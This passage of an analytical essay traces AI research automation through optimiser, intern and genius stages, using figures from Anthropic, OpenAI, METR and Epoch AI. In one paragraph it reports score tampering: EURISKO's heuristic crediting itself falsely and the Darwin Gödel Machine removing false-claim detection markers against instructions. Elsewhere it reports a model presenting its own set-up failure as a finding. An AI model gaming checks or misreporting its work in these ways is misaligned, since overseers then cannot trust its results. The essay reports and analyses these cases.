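Karpathy's 11% looks tiny next to the results of Anthropic's training-speed test, described earlier. The average speedup in that test rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. A skilled person working for four to eight hours achieves a speedup of 4 times.

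Much of the difference from Karpathy's result may come from the starting code. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. A wasteful program can become 52 times faster, while a carefully tuned one may have only a few per cent left to gain.

Late progress also looks larger when reported as a multiple of the original speed than as time saved. If the original program takes 100 minutes, a speedup of 3 times cuts this to 33 minutes, 4 times to 25, and 52 times to just under 2. Doubling the speed again would save less than one more minute.

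The useful comparison is of models with each other and with people on the same task. On that basis, Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. This is fair for a contest that lasts about a working day, but a person with a month might achieve much more than a fourfold improvement.

The loop stayed the same throughout. The scores rose because Anthropic trained better models, which proposed better changes. The test therefore shows how strong an optimiser Claude has become, but not that optimising code made it stronger.

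### What a fixed score leaves out

An optimiser cannot determine whether its score is the right one. Yampolskiy imagines two programs, one better at chess and the other better at poker. Neither is simply the better program, so someone has to decide how much each game matters before an optimiser can start work. The same problem arises when a change makes an AI better at mathematics but worse at following instructions.

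In mid-2026 humans still chose which part of the code an AI should improve, according to Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI. Yang told Schlak that AI is not yet good enough at checking its own results. Jeff Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build an AI that sets its own research questions, which would require going beyond the optimiser stage.

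An optimiser will raise its score even when the score is a poor measure, sometimes by tampering with how it is computed. EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, depending partly on the discoveries it had led to. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the maximum, but Lenat found that it did no useful work. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in 2025. To stop it from claiming to have run tests that it hadn't, its developers used special markers in its output to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to.

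Lenat dealt with the cheating heuristic by moving some of the code where EURISKO could not change it. This prevents tampering, but it does not help when the scoring rules have a loophole. Under the 1981 Traveller rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough to run the ship.

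Lenat admitted that most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes of this kind and might have little use in real naval design, but his aim was to win the tournament. The organisers closed the loopholes they had seen, but their new rules contained others, which EURISKO used to win in 1982.

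## The intern stage: carrying out tasks that people define

At the intern stage, a person chooses the task and judges the result, and the AI does the work in between. For example, if a person asks the AI to find out why a new model is worse at French, the AI has to choose a method, notice when something has gone wrong and report its findings in a way that someone can check.

Systems at the intern stage can need very different amounts of help. One may need a correction every few minutes, while another can take a goal in the evening and have an answer by morning. Progress within this stage is therefore better judged by how often a system succeeds without help than by how much work it does.

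### One task from instruction to review

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model wastes effort because its training text contains many copies of the same web pages. The researcher gives the question to an AI agent:

1. The researcher writes the instruction. The agent should train two small models, one on the original text and one on the text without the copies, and compare how well they predict pages that neither has seen.
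2. The agent finds the training code and writes a program that removes copies. It has to settle points that the instruction left open, such as whether two pages count as copies if only the date differs.
3. The agent starts both training runs. One runs out of memory, so the agent makes that model process fewer pages at a time and restarts it.
4. The agent compares the finished models and reports that removing the copies helped.
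5. The researcher reads the report and spots a mistake. The agent changed a setting in only one of the runs, so the setting could explain the difference. The researcher asks for the other run again with the same setting.
6. The agent repeats the run and finds a smaller benefit. The researcher decides whether it is large enough to justify using the method in the company's next model.

The agent did nearly all the work, and its code ran without errors. But its first conclusion was unsound, and it took someone who understood the purpose of the comparison to notice. A more capable intern would have changed the setting in both runs, leaving the researcher only to ask the question and assess the answer.

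Some tasks are much easier to check. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little written context about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days a person would normally have needed. The engineer could tell that the fix worked because the jobs stopped crashing, without having to follow every step.

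When there is no such signal, people who delegate the work still have a lot to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which coding agents worked on ageing scientific programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results.

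### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly predicted that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

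This definition sets no success rate and allows people to help. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. The announcement therefore means that OpenAI's agents can do such tasks, but not that they usually finish them alone.

OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours each would reach this figure. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong approach adds a full workday to the total.

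OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type of work, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, as they would with an intern.

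There were also signs that the agents were useful. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

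The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. However, in the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The experiment on duplicate pages would count as a success of this kind.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, focuses on how often agents succeed without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

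Running time had grown to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August.

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). One likely reason is that a failing training run often shows clear symptoms, such as a sudden rise in the error rate. Inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

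Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output, and criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

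### How OpenAI counted successes

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent rather than human graders to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. The results, including the published chart, leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out unclear results can change the success rate considerably. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded. The unclear tasks may well be the ones with the least obvious right answers, in which case excluding them would make the agents look better at research than they are.

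The overall success rate also depends on which tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate, and their choices changed during the year. Suppose they delegated only monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If a quarter of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 38.5%. If three-quarters were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, even though the agents had not improved.

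The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in OpenAI's success rate. The rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder problems as trust grows. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Giving each new model the same tasks would separate improvement in the models from changes in what researchers delegate, but it would no longer measure performance on the researchers' daily work.

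### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic released similar figures in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of the code at 90% or more, but that includes experimental code and short scripts. The 80% figure covers only code that went into production, and some of the rest was also generated automatically. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

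Anthropic also grouped Claude's work by how clearly the person had specified it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The crashing training jobs were one such task. These tasks still belong to the intern stage because the engineer sets the goal, even when Claude chooses the method.

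Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI grouped them by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem may take only an hour. The companies also used different judges. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude read the record of each session and counted it as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Users sometimes don't notice a mistake and so don't correct it, and the judge might miss it too.

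A session that counts as a success may also fall short of what an employer would expect of a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. Epoch AI's tasks are not Anthropic's, so this does not show that the 76% figure is wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that the successful sessions match the work of a competent employee.

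Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not all of them agreed. The volume of code had made human review a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused failures of its website.

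Anthropic later began to measure how much of its research Claude leads. It counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index weights each task by the human working time it involves, and it too relies partly on Claude's ratings. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use.

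### Controlled trials of programmers

None of these figures measures how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 to find out. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), the trial included 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers worked on open-source projects they already knew well. They listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

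Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Dubach (2026) notes that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the one for the returning programmers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

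METR considered the new results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If this programmer submitted only a task that AI cuts from 10 hours to 9, the measured saving would be 10%. Adding one of the 20-hour tasks would raise the saving to 63%, because the total would fall from 30 hours to 11.

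Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A programmer may give a task to an agent and do something else for the 40 minutes that the agent runs. If the trial counts all 40 minutes, the task looks slow even though it took little of the programmer's attention. Several programmers told METR that this made their time hard to report.

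METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, and probably by more than its raw results showed, but it called its data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports some caution about very high estimates. It put the average speedup at 6%, rising to 12% for tasks on which the programmers had expected a substantial gain and 25% for the programmer who gained most. However, no reanalysis can include the tasks that programmers never submitted.

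### Why the estimates differ

An eightfold rise in code, a trial result of a few per cent and the impressions of people who use AI every day are hard to reconcile. Part of the gap arises because METR's first trial tested tools from early 2025, and its second began before the strongest coding agents of 2026 existed. But the measures would differ even if everyone had used the same model at the same time.

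A count of AI output includes work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to them for four years, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

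How much extra code raises productivity depends on what the code is worth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A critic replied that good companies hold programmers responsible for the quality of what they submit, so quality would have to fall a long way for the guess to be right. But high-quality code can still have little value. For example, a well-written tool that someone uses once may be worth much less than ten lines that fix a training run.

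Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figure to reach a higher estimate. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the condition. Suppose that research output is proportional to

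(useful code)<sup>1/3</sup> × (other work)<sup>2/3</sup>

If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much useful code doubles the output. If eight times as many lines amount to only four times as much useful code, output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Doubling the amount of code therefore produces much less than double the research, even if all the code is good.

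People who estimate their own gains from AI have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate their gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and question framing.

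Respondents to METR's own survey (2026) gave more modest answers, saying that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Value also differs from speed, since someone might do a task better without finishing it sooner.

Estimates of the time AI saves can use records of people's work instead of their memories, but they still involve guesswork. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. They cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use Claude, presumably because they expected it to help.

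Speeding up some tasks also has a limited effect on a whole job. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development, so most of the work would remain even if code could be written instantly. This is one reason someone can truthfully report a tenfold gain on one task and a much smaller gain over a month.

The newest self-estimates are higher still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. Cotra gets a similar figure, about 10-fold, by working backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration and that researchers' labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better methods. Cotra calls the result very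 uncertain.

METR has since tried a trial design that does not require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave every participant eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the result compares one model with another, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The task also had a fixed score, running time, so it tested people working with an optimiser more than with an intern.

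## The genius stage: choosing problems and inventing methods

The genius stage requires research taste and the ability to invent new methods, so an AI that does an intern's work a hundred times faster is still at the intern stage.

Suppose a company can afford ten large experiments this month and its staff have suggested 200. An intern can run any of them. Picking the right ten takes taste, and so does telling whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Anthropic says its employees, with help from capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

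Taste in problems and the ability to invent methods don't always go together. A mathematician can invent a new argument to prove a famous conjecture that someone else chose, and a research director can pick the right project without inventing anything. By December 2026, AI models had invented methods that astonished leading mathematicians, but there was little evidence that they could choose problems well.

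### Signs to look for

Novelty alone is weak evidence of invention, because new ideas are easy to produce and most are useless. The evidence is stronger if experts adopt a method, rework it and extend it to cases its inventor did not cover. The method should also be missing from the model's training data, unlike the search methods that GPT-4 wrote into the Self-Taught Optimizer.

We can judge research taste by whether the chosen directions produce useful results. One success is weak evidence, since anyone who pursues twenty directions may get lucky with one. A fairer test would let a model decide how to use a tenth of a laboratory's computing power for a year, then compare the results with what people achieved using an equal share. This would be slow and expensive, and most existing evidence is less direct.

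### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The clearest case of invention so far concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. This is one of the most common operations in computing. If two matrices each have *n* rows and *n* columns, their product has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. The standard method uses *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*<sup>3</sup> in all, which is a billion when *n* is 1,000.

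The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can reach, or come as close to as one likes. It describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger:

| Exponent | Origin | Growth in work when the number of rows doubles | Growth when it rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Standard method | 8 times | 1 billion times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times | about 260 million times |
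| 2.371 | Best method before OpenAI's | 5.2 times | about 13 million times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 4.8 times | about 5.6 million times |
| 2 | Lowest conceivable value | 4 times | 1 million times |

The mathematician Volker Strassen was the first to get below 3. He reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). His method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so a program can split a large matrix into blocks, split the blocks again, and save one multiplication in eight each time. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of splitting reduce the total from about 1.07 billion multiplications to 282 million.

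Over the next half-century, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to produce all *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected the true value to be 2. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in this. Aaronson doubted it, but only because nobody had a strong argument either way.

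OpenAI's answer for the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI's model showed on 2 October that methods can have exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

### What the AI invented

Before OpenAI's work, the most recent improvement had lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a change of less than 0.0002. OpenAI's model lowered it by 0.12. The earlier records came from refining Strassen's "laser method", starting from an identity that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. The model instead started from polynomial multiplication and combined a new construction with a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s.

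Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilds the argument in a more elementary form. A polynomial is an expression such as 3 + 5*z*, which a computer can store as a list of coefficients, here 3 and 5. Suppose a program has to multiply a polynomial *A* by four others, *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>4</sub>, each with two coefficients. Instead of doing four multiplications, it can multiply *A* by three differences, shift the results and add them:

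*A*(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *zP*<sub>2</sub>) + *zA*(*P*<sub>2</sub> − *zP*<sub>3</sub>) + *z*<sup>2</sup>*A*(*P*<sub>3</sub> − *zP*<sub>4</sub>) = *AP*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sup>3</sup>*AP*<sub>4</sub>

All the middle terms cancel. Multiplying by *z* only moves the coefficients one place along the list, so the two remaining products don't overlap. The program can read off *AP*<sub>1</sub> and then use the differences to work out the others.

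This does not yet save anything, because each difference has three coefficients and the program must handle nine input coefficients, while the original four polynomials had eight. But a longer chain of differences leaves a gap between the two remaining products. Pass fits part of another product into this gap, tagged with an extra symbol so that any overlap drops out of the final answer. A chain of *c* multiplications then gives *c* + 2 results, which is enough to produce a saving. The trick generalises a construction by OpenAI's model that got three results from one multiplication.

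Pass then applies the trick in many variables at once and carries it over to matrices. For any chosen *c*, the method can get as close as one likes to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is better than the old record. With *c* = 100 it gives 2.261, and with *c* = 1,000 it gives 2.251. When *c* is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

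The November proof had to cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. As Maier explains, such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate result limits how far these networks can be compressed, and enough rounds would exceed that limit.

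Before this, the best lower bounds were only a constant multiple of *n*<sup>2</sup>, such as 2.5*n*<sup>2</sup>. The new bound, *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2, is weaker for matrices with fewer than about 625 rows but grows faster. For a million rows, it is about 16 trillion multiplications or divisions, compared with 2.5 trillion for the old one. Aaronson was more surprised by this half of the result than by the value itself, because he had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

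Experts took up the October method within weeks, so by the test of expert adoption it is an invention at the genius stage. Shpilka (2026) published an account of it, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, on 27 October, and Pass published another three days later. OpenAI's original proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct them, and both papers supplied explicit ones. Others extended the result from complex numbers to other number systems.

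However, it will not speed up real computers. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constant factors are so large that it would be faster only for matrices far larger than any people use.

### Who chose the problems

The matrix result was part of a much larger effort. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training the model on 28 August 2026 and that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

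The model invented methods for solving problems that people had chosen. People had also done much of the work of deciding which problems mattered, because mathematicians had been asking some of these questions for decades.

The same is true of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two quantities computed from a matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. These formulas differ only in a sign, but computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, and theorists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent is far harder to compute. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

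Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs appear to use similar techniques. Both compress a calculation in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, one of the oldest tricks in the field. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that the computer scientist Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack a closely related question, so the models did more than complete a plan people had already drawn up.

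Aaronson also describes a faster algorithm, published by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from people. The researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. This reverses the usual roles of supervisor and intern, in which the supervisor supplies the ideas.

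### Inventing methods in AI research

Mathematical ability matters to the proposed stages only if it comes with an ability to improve AI. Anthropic tested that second ability more directly in April 2026, when it gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

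The project measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. On the same illustrative scale, people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, using about $18,000 of computing.

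The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while the two people they were compared with would have put in about 80 in a 40-hour week. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies release. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models in the experiment, much as an optimiser exploits the details of its score. A method has to work at full scale before it can help to build a successor.

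Epoch AI got a much less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, in which models try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The paper's technique trains a model to teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

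InnovationEval had so far used only one human paper for comparison, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a good paper on demand. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models that settle famous conjectures must already be brilliant AI researchers.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research taste. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It then showed different Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

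Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 cases. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%, or about 17 more cases.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages are not evidence that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

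If the 64% and 20% figures are taken at face value, a model would win most of the comparisons in a session only when more than about two-thirds of the session's decisions were detours. Few competent researchers go wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that Claude became better at spotting a bad direction, at least as another copy of Claude judged it. The test does not cover the choice of project, since a person had already decided what each session would investigate.

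### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, and the results also bear on judgement. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met on average 65% of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet.

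*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a person with good taste would have suspected the set-up first.

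In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference could be a serious handicap for an AI that improves itself. It has to abandon its own approach when a better one appears, and it can't do this reliably if it overrates its own work. An outside score would correct the mistake, but much research has no such score.

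The score of Epoch AI's leading model still rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so the last 18 points could take much longer than the previous 17.

### Can AI learn research taste?

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI models lack at first and later acquire. Earlier models failed to explain why a joke was funny or to work out what another person believed, and later models learned to do both. The improvement on the 129 detours fits this pattern, as does the fact that OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

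Anthropic also argues that AI research needs less taste than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so a few people with good judgement could direct many agents.

This may well be enough to speed up AI development, but it does not get an AI to the genius stage, because people would still supply the direction. Incremental research also involves more judgement than the description suggests, since someone has to decide what to make larger and which of the many things that break are worth fixing.

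Sceptics can reply that the successes in mathematics depend on checking that is easy and certain. A computer can check a suitably written proof, so a model can attempt thousands of problems and its developers can discard the failures. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups of papers answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for only about 9% of the problems it received. That is an excellent record for mathematics, but a company could not afford to base its main training runs on ideas with a 9% success rate. Checkable proofs are also useful for training, because developers can reward a model for each correct one.

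Choosing a research direction offers much less feedback. Results may take months and depend partly on luck, and nobody finds out what the rejected direction would have achieved. Small experiments are quicker, but the supervision project showed that their results may not hold at full scale. Automated judges are not yet a safe substitute either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI agents that take research from an idea to a written paper, concluded that the automated reviewer it tested can't be trusted on its own.

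Checking cannot fully explain the mathematical results, though. A proof checker only tests the arguments it is given, and there are far too many possible proofs to try at random. To find the network argument behind the 9/4 lower bound, the model had to pursue a long detour whose value would become clear only near the end. Doing so took a kind of taste, although someone else had chosen the problem.

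The disagreement is therefore about whether judgement that a model learns on easily checked tasks will transfer to tasks that are hard to check. InnovationEval gives some reason for doubt. It had a clear numerical measure of success, but each attempt required an experiment, and the models fell far short of the human technique. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who imagines a future for mathematics that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help to check and carry out those ideas. People would then still choose the direction of research, even in the field where AI has done best.

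Anthropic leaves open whether more computing power and data will give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. If they don't, it says, progress might need a new idea on the scale of the transformer. People would have to find that idea if current models lack the judgement to do so.

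## The last stage: programs that work but that no human can follow

A design belongs to the beyond-understanding stage only if a human could not find out why it works, even with time and help. People also call a program or proof incomprehensible when it is too long to read, badly explained, or something they could never have thought of themselves. Those cases don't count as this stage, because people can still come to understand the program or proof.

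The clearest recent examples are mathematical proofs. They can fairly be compared with programs because many exist as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

### Too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. This limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. The release contained about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper for people to read (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

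Alpöge first said a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. Reading that many pages at ten minutes each, eight hours a day, would take 1,250 working days, or about five years.

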